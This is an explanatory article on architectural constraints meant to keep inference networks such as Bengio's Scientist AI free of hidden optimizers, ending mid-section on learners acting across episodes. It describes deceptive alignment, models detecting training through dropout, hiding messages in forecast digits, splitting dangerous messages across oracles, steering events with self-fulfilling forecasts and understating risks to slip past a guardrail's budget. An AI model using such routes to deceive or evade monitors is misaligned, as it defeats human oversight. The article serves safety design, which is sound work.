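# Architectural constraints meant to limit internal optimization in inference networks

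## Inference networks and the worry about hidden optimizers

An inference network is a trained neural network that takes a question with its context and estimates the probability of an answer. For example, a doctor might describe a patient and ask how likely a particular diagnosis is, or an engineer might describe a planned action and ask how likely it is to injure someone. Because the network only returns a number between 0 and 1, it looks far less dangerous than an agent, which observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals.

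Training determines the network's internal procedure, which no one writes by hand. That procedure could run its own search in pursuit of some aim. Here, "hidden agency" means goal-directed behaviour that training produced and no designer specified. Designers who worry about it propose architectural constraints, which restrict what the network can output, remember and compute while it runs.

The main proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) laid out the research plan. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reworked the design and added a formal safety argument.

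### From wet grass to a trained network

The 2025 paper explains the underlying calculation with a lawn. Someone sees wet grass and wants to know whether it has rained. Suppose (the numbers are only for illustration) that it rains on 20% of nights, that rain leaves the grass wet 90% of the time, and that the grass is wet after 10% of dry nights because of sprinklers or dew. The 20% is the prior, the probability of rain before anyone looks at the lawn. The 90% is the likelihood, the probability that the rain hypothesis gives to what the observer saw. The posterior is the probability of rain after taking the wet grass into account, and Bayes' rule gives it:

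P(rain | wet) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

The same rule applies to scientific theories. A theory's prior halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The likelihood is higher for theories that fit the data better. To answer a question, an ideal reasoner averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

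No computer can do this exactly for interesting questions. The denominator has to cover every way the grass could have become wet, so the 10% figure includes the sprinkler, the dew, a burst pipe, melting snow, and all their combinations. Thirty unstated yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations, and each further fact doubles the count. Statisticians call summing over unstated facts marginalization, and this step makes exact inference intractable.

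Markov chain Monte Carlo, an older method, moves randomly among the possible explanations and averages over those it visits. It is slow, has to start again for every query, and can stay near one group of explanations and miss another. Amortized inference does most of the computation in advance. Reasoning from causes to effects is usually easy, so a program can take a theory and generate as many synthetic observations as needed. Designers train a network on these cases, adjusting its weights until its answers approach the ones Bayes' rule requires. The trained network then gives an approximate posterior in one quick pass.

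Bengio and colleagues use training objectives whose single best solution is the correct posterior, so more computing power should bring the network closer to it. (The exception is a question whose premises have probability zero, which has no uniquely right answer.) But a network trained for a finite time only approximates the posterior. The posterior is a mathematical quantity with no preferences about outcomes, but the network is a physical computation that comes close to it on the queries its designers have tried. The worry about hidden optimizers concerns what else that computation might be doing.

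### The two versions of Scientist AI

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model acts as a theory generator, proposing causal explanations of the data, ideally in proportion to their posterior probability. An inference machine, an inference network in the sense above, takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the answer's probability, averaged over the theories. Both parts work on statements in ordinary or formal language, so that people can read the theories.

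The 2026 design divides the labour differently. Its central network, the Predictor, estimates posterior probabilities, including those of the explanations. A second network, the Explainer, suggests these explanations, which are statements that might bear on the question, but it does not determine whether they are true. If the question is whether a conjecture holds, the Explainer might offer a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how probable the sketch is and how probable the conjecture would be if the sketch were sound, and the system averages over several such suggestions. The Predictor can also answer directly, without using explanations. In a well-trained system the direct and averaged answers agree, because probabilities have to satisfy the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), where z runs over the possible explanations. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that a predictor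 that violates this law gives answers that depend on how someone breaks up the question.

The scaffold is ordinary program code around the networks that calls them, stores their results and decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, it runs a guardrail that uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. The system as a whole may therefore pursue goals, such as avoiding that harm, but the design puts those goals in code that people can audit and is meant to keep them out of the learned weights.

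Two training rules also matter. The first is to record statements in the training data as claims rather than facts. If a pamphlet claims that the Earth is flat, the training set records that the pamphlet made the claim, and the Predictor must infer the Earth's shape from all the evidence. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop the network from picking up human drives by imitating human text. The second rule is consequence-invariant training, which never rewards or selects a network for the effects of its released answers.

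Most of this is still a specification. The 2026 paper specifies what the data-labelling step must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and it leaves the empirical tests to future work. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic donors. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic essay from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that monitors other companies' AI systems.

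Some parts of the design already exist. Researchers have trained networks to sample causal models roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, but when the 2025 paper appeared they had done so only for short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than frontier models. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues proposed to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a guardrail, but the full design calls for a network trained from scratch because a model pre-trained on human text may already have absorbed human goals. A successful guardrail in 2027 would therefore be only partial evidence for the full design if it starts from an existing language model.

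### How a predictor could come to contain an optimizer

The standard account of the worry comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score well on a criterion represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are likewise optimized, by training, but do not search themselves.

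But training can also produce a network that does its own searching, if searching is a good way to do the task. The criterion the network uses in that search is its learned objective, which is whatever happened to work during training. This is distinct from the training objective, the score that programmers write and the training algorithm uses to select the network's weights.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would score the same in training, but they would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues also draw a looser analogy to evolution, though they caution against relying on it heavily. Natural selection favoured reproductive success, but it produced people who plan for other goals and sometimes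 decide to have no children.

The worry about hidden optimizers applies even to a network that only predicts, because predicting can call for search. For example, a good way to estimate the probability that a strong chess player will move the queen is to examine candidate moves and look ahead, much as the player does. Something similar holds for forecasting what a company or an army will do. Even in the wet lawn example, a network could search through candidate explanations. The search criterion could also be wrong. A network trained mostly on questions that experts answer correctly could learn to search for what an expert would say. It would score very well in training but give wrong answers wherever the experts are wrong.

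A worse failure, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, occurs when a network has a different objective and meets the training objective only as a means to its own. Such a network would benefit from knowing when it is in training. Researchers at LawZero have reported that language models can recognise dropout (a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network) applied to their internal activations. They raise the possibility that models could use this to detect training without relying on the data.

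Nobody knows how likely any of this is in a pure predictor. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the conditions under which training produces optimizers were very poorly understood. More recent alarm is about agents. Bengio's September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes agents that escaped containment and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. Developers train and deploy those systems to act, so the incidents are a good reason to look for alternatives to agents but rather weak evidence about networks trained only to match a posterior. Bengio and colleagues still list a hidden optimizer as a remaining concern for their own design. It would sit in the Predictor's weights and give generally coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that training is very unlikely to produce one.

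### Search, goals and a way to act

Discussions of hidden optimizers often run together three things that can occur separately.

One kind of internal optimization is search inside a computation. A route planner searches thousands of roads and stops when it has found a short path. It does not optimize for whether anyone drives that path. An inference network that searches for explanations of a wet lawn works the same way, and its designers intend it to search. Bengio and colleagues describe planning and reasoning as optimization problems and include the search for a good explanation among their examples, so a rule against all internal search would also rule out much reasoning.

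Another is a goal beyond giving the present answer. A network has such a goal if it chooses its output to affect what happens after someone reads it, for instance by lowering a risk estimate so that a project goes ahead. Showing that a network performs search does not show that it has such a goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but they add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

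The last is a way to affect the world. The 2025 paper mentions a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but cannot do this. An inference network can, because people read its numbers and act on them. A published election forecast can change how people vote even if the network that made it has no preference about who wins.

The 2025 paper has its own version of this division, the three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another that the evidence doesn't call for. On this account, a classifier trained to fit its data has no goal-directedness, but one that artificially gives double weight to one class does. Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it, which includes internal search and much more. The paper argues that a system needs all three to pose the dangers described,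 and that removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Scientist AI targets two of them for redundancy. It limits affordances to outputting probabilities and is supposed to have no goal-directedness.

The claim is plausible, but each pillar comes in degrees, and two of the three cannot be removed entirely, because an inference network is useless if it has no intelligence or if nobody reads its answers. Goal-directedness is the only pillar a designer could hope to remove completely, but it is also the hardest to check. As Hubinger and colleagues stress, whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and not on its input-output behaviour, so a long record of good answers cannot show whether it is one. The case for architectural constraints is that a designer who cannot confirm that the network has no goal can still limit its means of pursuing one.

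Designers have several such restrictions to choose from:

- The network may output only a probability, so it cannot write an essay, run a program or send a message.
- It keeps no memory between queries and its weights stay frozen in use, so that each answer depends on the current query and nothing carries over to the next.
- A cap on the computation behind each answer limits how long a chain of reasoning, or of scheming, can run before the number appears.
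- Several networks, trained independently for the same task, answer the same question, and the scaffold treats disagreement between them as a warning.
- One component proposes hypotheses and another scores them, so that a bad proposal gains influence only if the scorer also gets it wrong.

Each of these constraints should be assessed for how much it limits hidden agency and how much it reduces capability. The loss of capability also affects safety, because a developer who finds the constrained network too weak can loosen the constraint. This takes little effort. Bengio and colleagues note that anyone could turn the system they propose into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query.

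## Limiting the output to a probability

Unlike a system that writes free text, an inference network that returns only a probability cannot argue, flatter, threaten or give instructions. The person asking writes both the question and the candidate answer, and the network only fills in a number. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a system programmed to give the answer most likely to come true may, if it is free to choose the wording, choose wording that makes the answer come true.

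Recent experiments give some idea of how much persuasive power a network loses when it can output only a probability instead of text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had almost 7,000 people hold text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The AI systems moved people's views on policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win cash prizes. In a separate test, an AI system raised the average donation to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

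The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they said more. They wrote 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 claims, and its 4.1-point lead over coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and people mostly failed to notice the inaccuracies.

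A network limited to probabilities can only give a number for a claim the user wrote, so it cannot supply the many claims that the AI systems' advantage appears to depend on. Shortening the text achieves much less, since the slowed-down AI still matched coached champions. But the experiments did not include a system that could only give numbers, and none of the participants were relying on a forecast, as users of an inference network do.

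### Two designs for a safe oracle

The idea of restricting an AI to answering questions predates Scientist AI. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions, and found that even this presents considerable control problems. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two remedies. They assumed a worst case in which an arbitrarily intelligent oracle maximizes its reward, and at least one possible output would earn the highest reward by persuading or tricking people into releasing the oracle.

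Their low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a short list L, which its designers have checked for dangerous messages. If L is a list of companies and the question is which share will do best next week, the reward for answer o could be

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With eleven companies, the best pick earns 1, the sixth-best earns 0.5 and the worst earns 0. The reward must depend on this one answer only. An oracle that also cared about later rewards could give a series of answers that are harmless one at a time and dangerous together.

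The counterfactual oracle can give longer answers, but it earns a reward only when nobody reads them. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². Manipulating readers earns nothing, because whenever there are readers the reward is already zero. The best strategy is to report the value F would have on average if nobody saw the answer.

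What would happen if nobody saw a prediction can differ a lot from what happens once people see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. For example, it learned to predict 6 for a company that would have earned 6, but publishing that prediction raised the profit to 7.8.

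The counterfactual oracle protects against hidden agency only if the trained system pursues the reward its designers wrote, which gives it no reason to manipulate anyone. A network that learned a different objective, as Hubinger and colleagues describe, might still try to influence its readers. The short list works whatever the network's objective is, because it excludes the dangerous message. Scientist AI's probability-only output is a restriction of this more robust kind.

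### How much a number can carry

An answer given as a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log2(101), or about 6.7 bits. A 294-word reply stored as plain text takes roughly 14,000 bits. But this limit applies to each answer separately, and a busy service gives many answers. A million 10-bit answers can carry 10 million bits, enough for 1.25 million characters of plain text, or about two novels.

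These figures are upper limits, since they assume that the network can output any value. If it must stay within two percentage points of the right answer to avoid suspicion, it can choose among only five values, or about 2.3 bits. A message hidden in the digits also needs a reader who knows the code. A human who sees 37% instead of 38% learns nothing from the difference, but another AI system that reads the stored answers might.

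Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how such a message could be assembled. Suppose that designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can verify the first half before running the second oracle. Otherwise, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Forecasts about distant events can't be verified this way, because nobody can check them for years.

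Rounding the probability and adding noise to it both reduce how much hidden information it can carry. Rounding removes the last digits, where a hidden message would reduce accuracy least. Noise scrambles those digits, but the network can still get a message through by repeating it over many answers. The noise should be the same each time someone repeats a question, or a user could remove it by averaging the answers.

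Rounding the probability or adding noise to it reduces accuracy mainly for rare events. Rounded to whole percentages, a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a risk of 1 in 100,000 both become zero, and noise of one percentage point would be much larger than either. This would disable Scientist AI's guardrail, which in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues measures the added risk in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p. A release that raised a risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 would increase the odds a hundredfold and the log-odds by 4.6, but the guardrail would detect no change after rounding.

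Designers could avoid much of this drawback by spacing the 101 permitted values evenly in log-odds, from one in a million up to 999,999 in a million. Each step would then change the odds by about a third, so a reader could tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, and the answer would still carry only 6.7 bits. Answers in the middle of the range would be coarser, with the next value above 50% at about 57%. Designers could also give the guardrail the full-precision number and round only what people see.

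However, the number of bits in an output is a poor measure of its influence. Limiting the output to a probability protects people well against persuasion, but hardly at all against a wrong number on a question that matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a yes-or-no oracle safe because neither word is likely to persuade anyone to release it, which is reasonable when the danger lies in the content of a message. But when the network serves as a guardrail, its output determines whether an action goes ahead, and a false 0.001 in place of 0.2 could let through a catastrophic one. Neither rounding nor random noise would correct an error of that size.

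### Whether a correct answer leaves any choice

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also give a reason not to expect wrong probabilities. For a network trained to match a posterior, each question normally has exactly one correct probability, so the network can't choose among equally correct answers. If it could, a hidden agent could choose the answer that served its purposes, and training would never penalize the choice.

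This fails for some questions. A conditional probability is a ratio,

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x)

and if the premise x is impossible, both the top and the bottom are zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective. Asked how likely a bridge is to collapse given that 7 is an even number, the network could return 0.01 or 0.99 without making a mistake. Logicians know a version of this as the principle of explosion, by which a contradiction implies everything.

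A premise can be impossible in less obvious ways than an even seven, for instance by contradicting a record deep in the training data. Very improbable premises also make the answer unreliable. If P(x) is one in a million, an error of one in ten million in the numerator changes the answer by 0.1. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the guardrail reject questions whose premise is impossible or falls below a small probability threshold. This is sensible, but it could block questions about unlikely disasters, which people often want to ask. It also relies on a network's estimate of how probable the premise is, so a hidden agent in that network could try to get a bad premise accepted.

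Approximation error is the more general problem because it affects every question, and a deliberate distortion within the usual error looks like ordinary imprecision. If errors of five percentage points are normal, a hidden agent can choose its answer from a ten-point range. Bengio and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the error and making the guardrail stricter to match. They expect existing statistical methods to help when a network has roughly the right theories but some details wrong. They concede that there is no such assurance against missing a good theory altogether, since nobody can search every possible theory.

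Error estimates also describe typical questions. The 2026 paper argues that, with enough training, a network will rarely be confident where the true posterior is uncertain, but it allows that any network with finite training may still have some questions where this happens. A hidden agent might need errors on only a few particular questions. A separate argument about coordinated deception addresses whether training could plausibly produce errors on just those questions.

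### Forecasts that change what they forecast

When a forecast affects the event it predicts, more than one forecast can be accurate, so even a perfectly accurate AI can have a choice of what to report. Researchers call forecasting of this kind performative prediction. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the chance that a bank will suffer a run. If the published figure is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.05. If it is 0.3 or higher, many of them withdraw their money and the chance is 0.9. A forecast of 0.5 would be wrong, because publishing it makes the true chance 0.9. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 would each be accurate once published.

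The 2026 paper states the condition for such a self-consistent forecast as

q = Q(y | x, do(released value = q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate and q is the number the scaffold releases. The "do" marks the release as an intervention, so the condition counts only what the release causes. It excludes, for example, the fact that a high forecast might be a sign that the bank was already weak. A solution is called a fixed point. The bank example has two, and some cases have none. If a forecast of 0.3 or more brought in the central bank and cut the chance to 0.05, while a lower forecast left the chance at 0.9, no published number would be accurate.

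A predictor that chose between forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 would in effect decide whether the bank had a run, and its record of accuracy would look perfect either way. It could favor one forecast even if it had no objective concerning banks. With squared error as the penalty, the expected penalty at a fixed point q is q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 at 0.05 and 0.09 at 0.9. A predictor that minimized its penalty and took its own influence into account would therefore choose 0.05. But if the higher fixed point were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the expected penalty there would be only 0.0099, and the same predictor would choose the forecast that made a run 99% likely, because that outcome would be easier to predict.

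Such a forecaster may even score better with an inaccurate forecast. Suppose that the chance of an event is 0.3 plus half the published forecast. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting chance, is 0.6, with an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 1 makes the chance 0.8 and has a lower expected squared error of 0.2. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that cases like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which honest forecasts score best when forecasts have no influence. In the paper's simulations, errors above 5 to 10% were common.

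Limiting the output to the probability of a single yes-or-no answer helps a little. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with two outcomes, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as designers like, if they know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. No rule can do this with three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, the rule must penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than the same errors at others, and where there are several fixed points it still favours the highest or the lowest.

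A better remedy is to change the training so that the forecaster gains nothing from its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues describe procedures that take the outcome probability produced by the last forecast, treat it as a fixed fact, move the next forecast towards it and repeat. Their version of the bank run has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated updating falls to 0.1 from a start of 0.5 and rises to 0.9 from a start of 0.7. The starting point determines which fixed point the procedure reaches, so it does not search for the outcome that best suits the forecaster. Scientist AI's consequence-invariant training is stricter, since it uses a fixed dataset and lets no training signal pass back through a released value.

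That removes the incentive, but someone or something still has to choose a number to publish. One response is to ask how likely the run is if nobody sees this forecast. The answer doesn't depend on what the network reports, so nobody has to choose. This is often the right question for warnings. If a dam has a 30% chance of failing when nobody hears the forecast, the engineers want to know that so they can reduce the risk. The question is less useful to investors, as the example of the invented companies showed.

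The counterfactual premise must also be possible, or the answer is again undefined. The 2017 oracle meets this condition because erasures sometimes happen. Scientist AI's scaffold sometimes withholds answers, so "nobody sees this forecast" should also have a positive probability. A more ambitious premise, such as that the AI was never built, could contradict the training data.

The other reply, from Bengio and colleagues in the 2026 paper, is to let the scaffold choose. Its code looks for the fixed points and picks one by a written rule that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted harm. In the bank example, it would publish 0.05. If there is no fixed point, it can release the number that comes closest to satisfying the condition. Rounding to whole percentages makes the search easy, because the scaffold can try all 101 values.

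This lets people see the choice, but it also means that the system openly decides which future to bring about. The method also depends on honest answers to the "do" questions. If the Predictor falsely reported that publishing 0.05 would lead to a 40% chance of a run, the scaffold would remove 0.05 from the list, leaving only 0.9. Even with the best rule for each forecast, a long series of accurate predictions might still steer events, a problem that the constraint on memory is meant to address.

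### What a number-only network cannot do

Producing a proof, a drug molecule or an experimental plan takes more than a probability, but a network that outputs only a number can still usefully judge designs that someone else proposes. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking a low-bandwidth oracle which research project on a list is most likely to succeed, funding its choice along with a random one, and rewarding it for the difference, though someone else still has to write the list. For scientific work, the 2025 paper proposes training a separate generator to suggest experiments, favouring those likely to distinguish between competing theories. The generator's output is richer than a number, so adding it brings back the kind of output that the designers had ruled out for the first network.

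A doctor who receives only "0.83" cannot tell whether the network accounted for the patient's allergy. In the 2026 design, the system can return the Explainer's statements along with the number. People can then check the reasoning, but the statements may also persuade them, and the people Hackenburg and colleagues studied were bad at spotting false claims in text. Having the Predictor evaluate each statement should help if the Predictor is reliable. The constraint therefore limits the Predictor, but it limits the whole system only if the designers also restrict the explanations.

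The loss of capability is smaller than it looks, because a program can use many probabilities to produce text. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could in principle reproduce the next-word predictions of an ordinary language model (Claim 4.9). A program gives the Predictor the beginning of a text and gets back the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

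This need not take many queries. The Predictor accepts questions that join statements with "or", so the program can ask whether the next token is in the first half of the vocabulary, choose a half at random in proportion to the answer, and repeat until one token remains. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes about 16 questions per token. A 300-word reply of about 400 tokens would then need about 6,400 queries, which is slow and takes a lot of computation, but a computer can easily do it.

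Bengio and colleagues offer the claim to reassure readers that their design gives up no fundamental ability, and they say they have not tested it. If it holds, a probability-only output slows the production of free text but does not prevent it. The rebuilt text would be a prediction of what some writer would say next, so if the writer were a skilled manipulator, an accurate Predictor would produce skilled manipulation. The network cannot start this process on its own, because a person or the scaffold has to ask the thousands of questions and assemble the answers. The same is true of an agent built by repeated querying. The protection from the output limit therefore depends on who may query the network, how often, and what code they run on the results.

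## Answering each query without memory of earlier ones

A single probability rarely changes much, but millions of them from one service can have a large effect if they all push events in the same direction. Scientist AI therefore limits what can carry over from one answer to the next. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues defines the Predictor as a stateless function, whose output depends only on the current question and context. In deployment, it has no memory that it could write to during one query and read during another.

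The 2025 paper describes how this would work in practice. Every call starts a fresh instance of the network. Some networks read a long text piece by piece and carry a running summary from each piece to the next, which engineers call recurrence. Bengio and colleagues allow recurrence within a query but reset the summary before the next query begins, so two identical calls should return the same number. (If the system averages over explanations that the Explainer samples at random, the scaffold also has to fix the random seed, for instance by computing it from the query.)

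Statelessness is easier to check than the absence of a goal because engineers don't need to understand the network's weights. They can read the code that calls the network, run each query in a new process and confirm that repeated queries get the same answer. Statelessness also makes audits easier, because an investigator can replay the query that produced a bad answer, change one detail and see whether the answer changes. A network with memory might answer the replay differently because of what it had processed in between.

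### Where information survives between queries

The weights are the same on every call, so anything that training put into them is always available. While they stay frozen, they can't record anything new. But information from one query can still reach another by a route outside the network:

- The text of a query can contain a history. The scaffold may attach earlier questions and answers, and a question about a project usually describes what has happened so far.
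- Stored outputs can come back as inputs. If a hospital writes each predicted risk into the patient's file, today's query contains yesterday's answer, along with any message hidden in its digits.
- Released answers change the world, and later queries describe the changed world. A forecast that moves a share price comes back as the new price.
- Later training can use records of what happened after deployment. Bengio and colleagues allow such records into an enlarged dataset for a future network, but not into the training of the current one.

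The 2025 paper considers a hidden agent that infers its situation from clues in the query. Bengio and colleagues suggest leaving any reference to the AI out of the query. For example, a question about a bridge would describe the bridge but not mention that an AI is advising the engineers. Where this is impossible, the query can stipulate that the AI has no contact with the outside world.

Neither safeguard works for the guardrail, because its queries are about the effects of releasing the AI's own output. A hidden agent would therefore learn most about its situation from the queries that matter most for safety.

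### Whether a goal needs memory

Bengio and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that an agent needs a persistent state. Having a goal involves an arbitrary choice of what to value, and the agent has to keep track of that choice to pursue the goal. Its state may also hold beliefs about its surroundings and itself. The 2026 paper more cautiously describes statelessness as a further mitigation against strategies that need a persistent state.

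The weakness in the 2025 argument is that frozen weights are a persistent state. They can encode a goal, and the network can pursue it without remembering earlier queries whenever the current query shows how far the plan has progressed. A mechanical thermostat keeps no record of past temperatures, but it can hold a room near 20°C using only its setting and the current temperature. A chess program can win by choosing each move from only the current board position and a few details such as castling rights, because the position shows how far its attack has progressed.

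These examples illustrate a general result about Markov decision processes, the standard model of sequential decisions, in which the agent observes everything relevant about the current situation. If there are finitely many situations and actions, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, some fixed rule for choosing an action from the current situation does at least as well as any strategy that also uses the past.

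A stateless network can't carry out a plan when the query doesn't show how far the plan has progressed. Someone entering a four-digit code on a keypad without a display has to remember how many digits they have pressed. A stateless network in the same position couldn't tell whether the second or the third digit came next.

Answering each query without memory also prevents a network from combining weak evidence across queries. Suppose a network starts with a 50% estimate that it is in real use rather than training, and each query contains a clue that is 1.5 times as likely to appear in real use as in training. One clue raises the estimate to 60%. Ten independent clues would raise it to 98%, but a stateless network starts again from 50% with each query. A hidden agent that waited to act until it was nearly sure it was in real use would have to find enough evidence in a single query.

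A stateless network also can't count queries, so it can't behave well for 999 and misbehave on the thousandth. However, it can misbehave on about one query in a thousand by responding to a rare feature of the text, and it can start misbehaving on a particular date if queries contain dates.

Memory may also affect whether training produces an internal optimizer. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that optimizers are more likely in architectures that allow a wide range of computations, such as recurrent networks and neural Turing machines, which have a memory they can read and write. They also discuss statefulness as a factor. *Notes on Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a reader's summary, attributes its effect to the ability to store intermediate results, which increases a model's capacity and lets it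 search more.

This supports Scientist AI's reset only in part, because the network can still store intermediate results while it works on one query. The reset does prevent a search from continuing across queries, unless a scaffold puts partial results into the next query. If working out a plan took 1,000 steps and each query allowed ten, a network with memory could finish after 100 queries, but a stateless one would start over with each query.

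### Steering with accurate forecasts

An example in the 2026 paper shows how much a stateless predictor can do when the query contains the current situation. A number z starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each turn. Before each move, a predictor publishes the probability that z will rise, and publishing it influences the outcome. When the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, the chance of a rise equals the forecast. (The printed formula reverses an inequality, which would make the chance one minus the forecast, but the surrounding text requires the two to be equal.) Every value in that range is therefore a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is accurate once published.

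Now suppose that the predictor's weights contain the target 20 and that it follows this rule:

- If z is below 20, forecast 3/4.
- If z is exactly 20, forecast 1/2.
- If z is above 20, forecast 1/4.

Below the target, the average move is

(3/4 × 1) + (1/4 × −1) = 1/2

so z covers the distance of 20 in about 40 moves, give or take 11. It then stays within three steps of the target about 97% of the time. A predictor that always forecast 1/2 would be just as accurate, but z would wander without direction. After 40 moves it would typically be about six steps from its starting point, and it would have reached 20 in only about one trial in 700.

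No accuracy check could distinguish these predictors. The steering predictor has no memory, and each forecast could come from a fresh copy of the network. It can still steer because the target is in its weights and each query supplies the position.

If designers left the position out of the query, the predictor would have to give the same forecast every time. It could still push z upwards by always forecasting 3/4, but it couldn't stop z at 20. After 1,000 moves, z would be near 500. Bengio and colleagues make a related point using numbers arranged in a ring, with a starting point shifted at random. A predictor that treats all possible shifts alike can't steer towards any particular number.

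Bengio and colleagues use the walk to show that a predictor satisfying consequence-invariance can't favour 20 over its mirror image, −20. They acknowledge that the condition still permits steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image.

Scientist AI has another defence here because its scaffold chooses among fixed points. A scaffold rule that picked the forecast closest to 1/2 would end the drift, provided the Predictor honestly reported that 1/2 was a fixed point. An auditor could also quickly find the rule causing the drift by submitting each position from 0 to 40 and looking at the forecasts. That would be much harder if the situation were a national economy rather than a single number.

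### Watching a whole series of answers

A guardrail that assesses one release at a time can miss a gradual drift. If 500 answers each raise the log-odds of some harm by 0.01 and these increases add up, the total increase of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would become about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues recognize that individually acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect. They treat the safety of the whole series as a separate assumption, which designers would have to check for each kind of harm and each deployment.

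The guardrail's context may also include a history of past queries. This makes drift easier to detect, but it restores the memory that statelessness removed. If the same network answers ordinary queries and guardrail queries, a hidden agent could use the history to track its plan's progress.

Keeping the record in ordinary code would avoid this. The scaffold could add up the predicted increases in risk, stop releasing answers when the total reached a limit, and never show the total to the network. Bengio and colleagues mention a risk budget of this kind but leave the details to future work. But the total consists of the Predictor's own estimates, so a Predictor that understated each increase would also keep the total low. Some of the monitoring therefore has to use other evidence, such as whether events keep moving in one direction after the forecasts come out.

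### Short-sighted learners that acted across episodes

A stateless network can't remember earlier queries when in use, but training can still select networks for effects that appear later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two small tests of this. In both, a learner can gain a future benefit by changing the data it will receive, but its designers want it to ignore that benefit.

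In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduces the error in the next.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

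| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but costs a full point in the next, so always defecting averages −1/2 per round and always cooperating averages 0. The training method counted only the current reward, so a learner that worked as intended would defect. The learner couldn't observe anything about earlier rounds, and its strategy was a single number, the probability of defecting.

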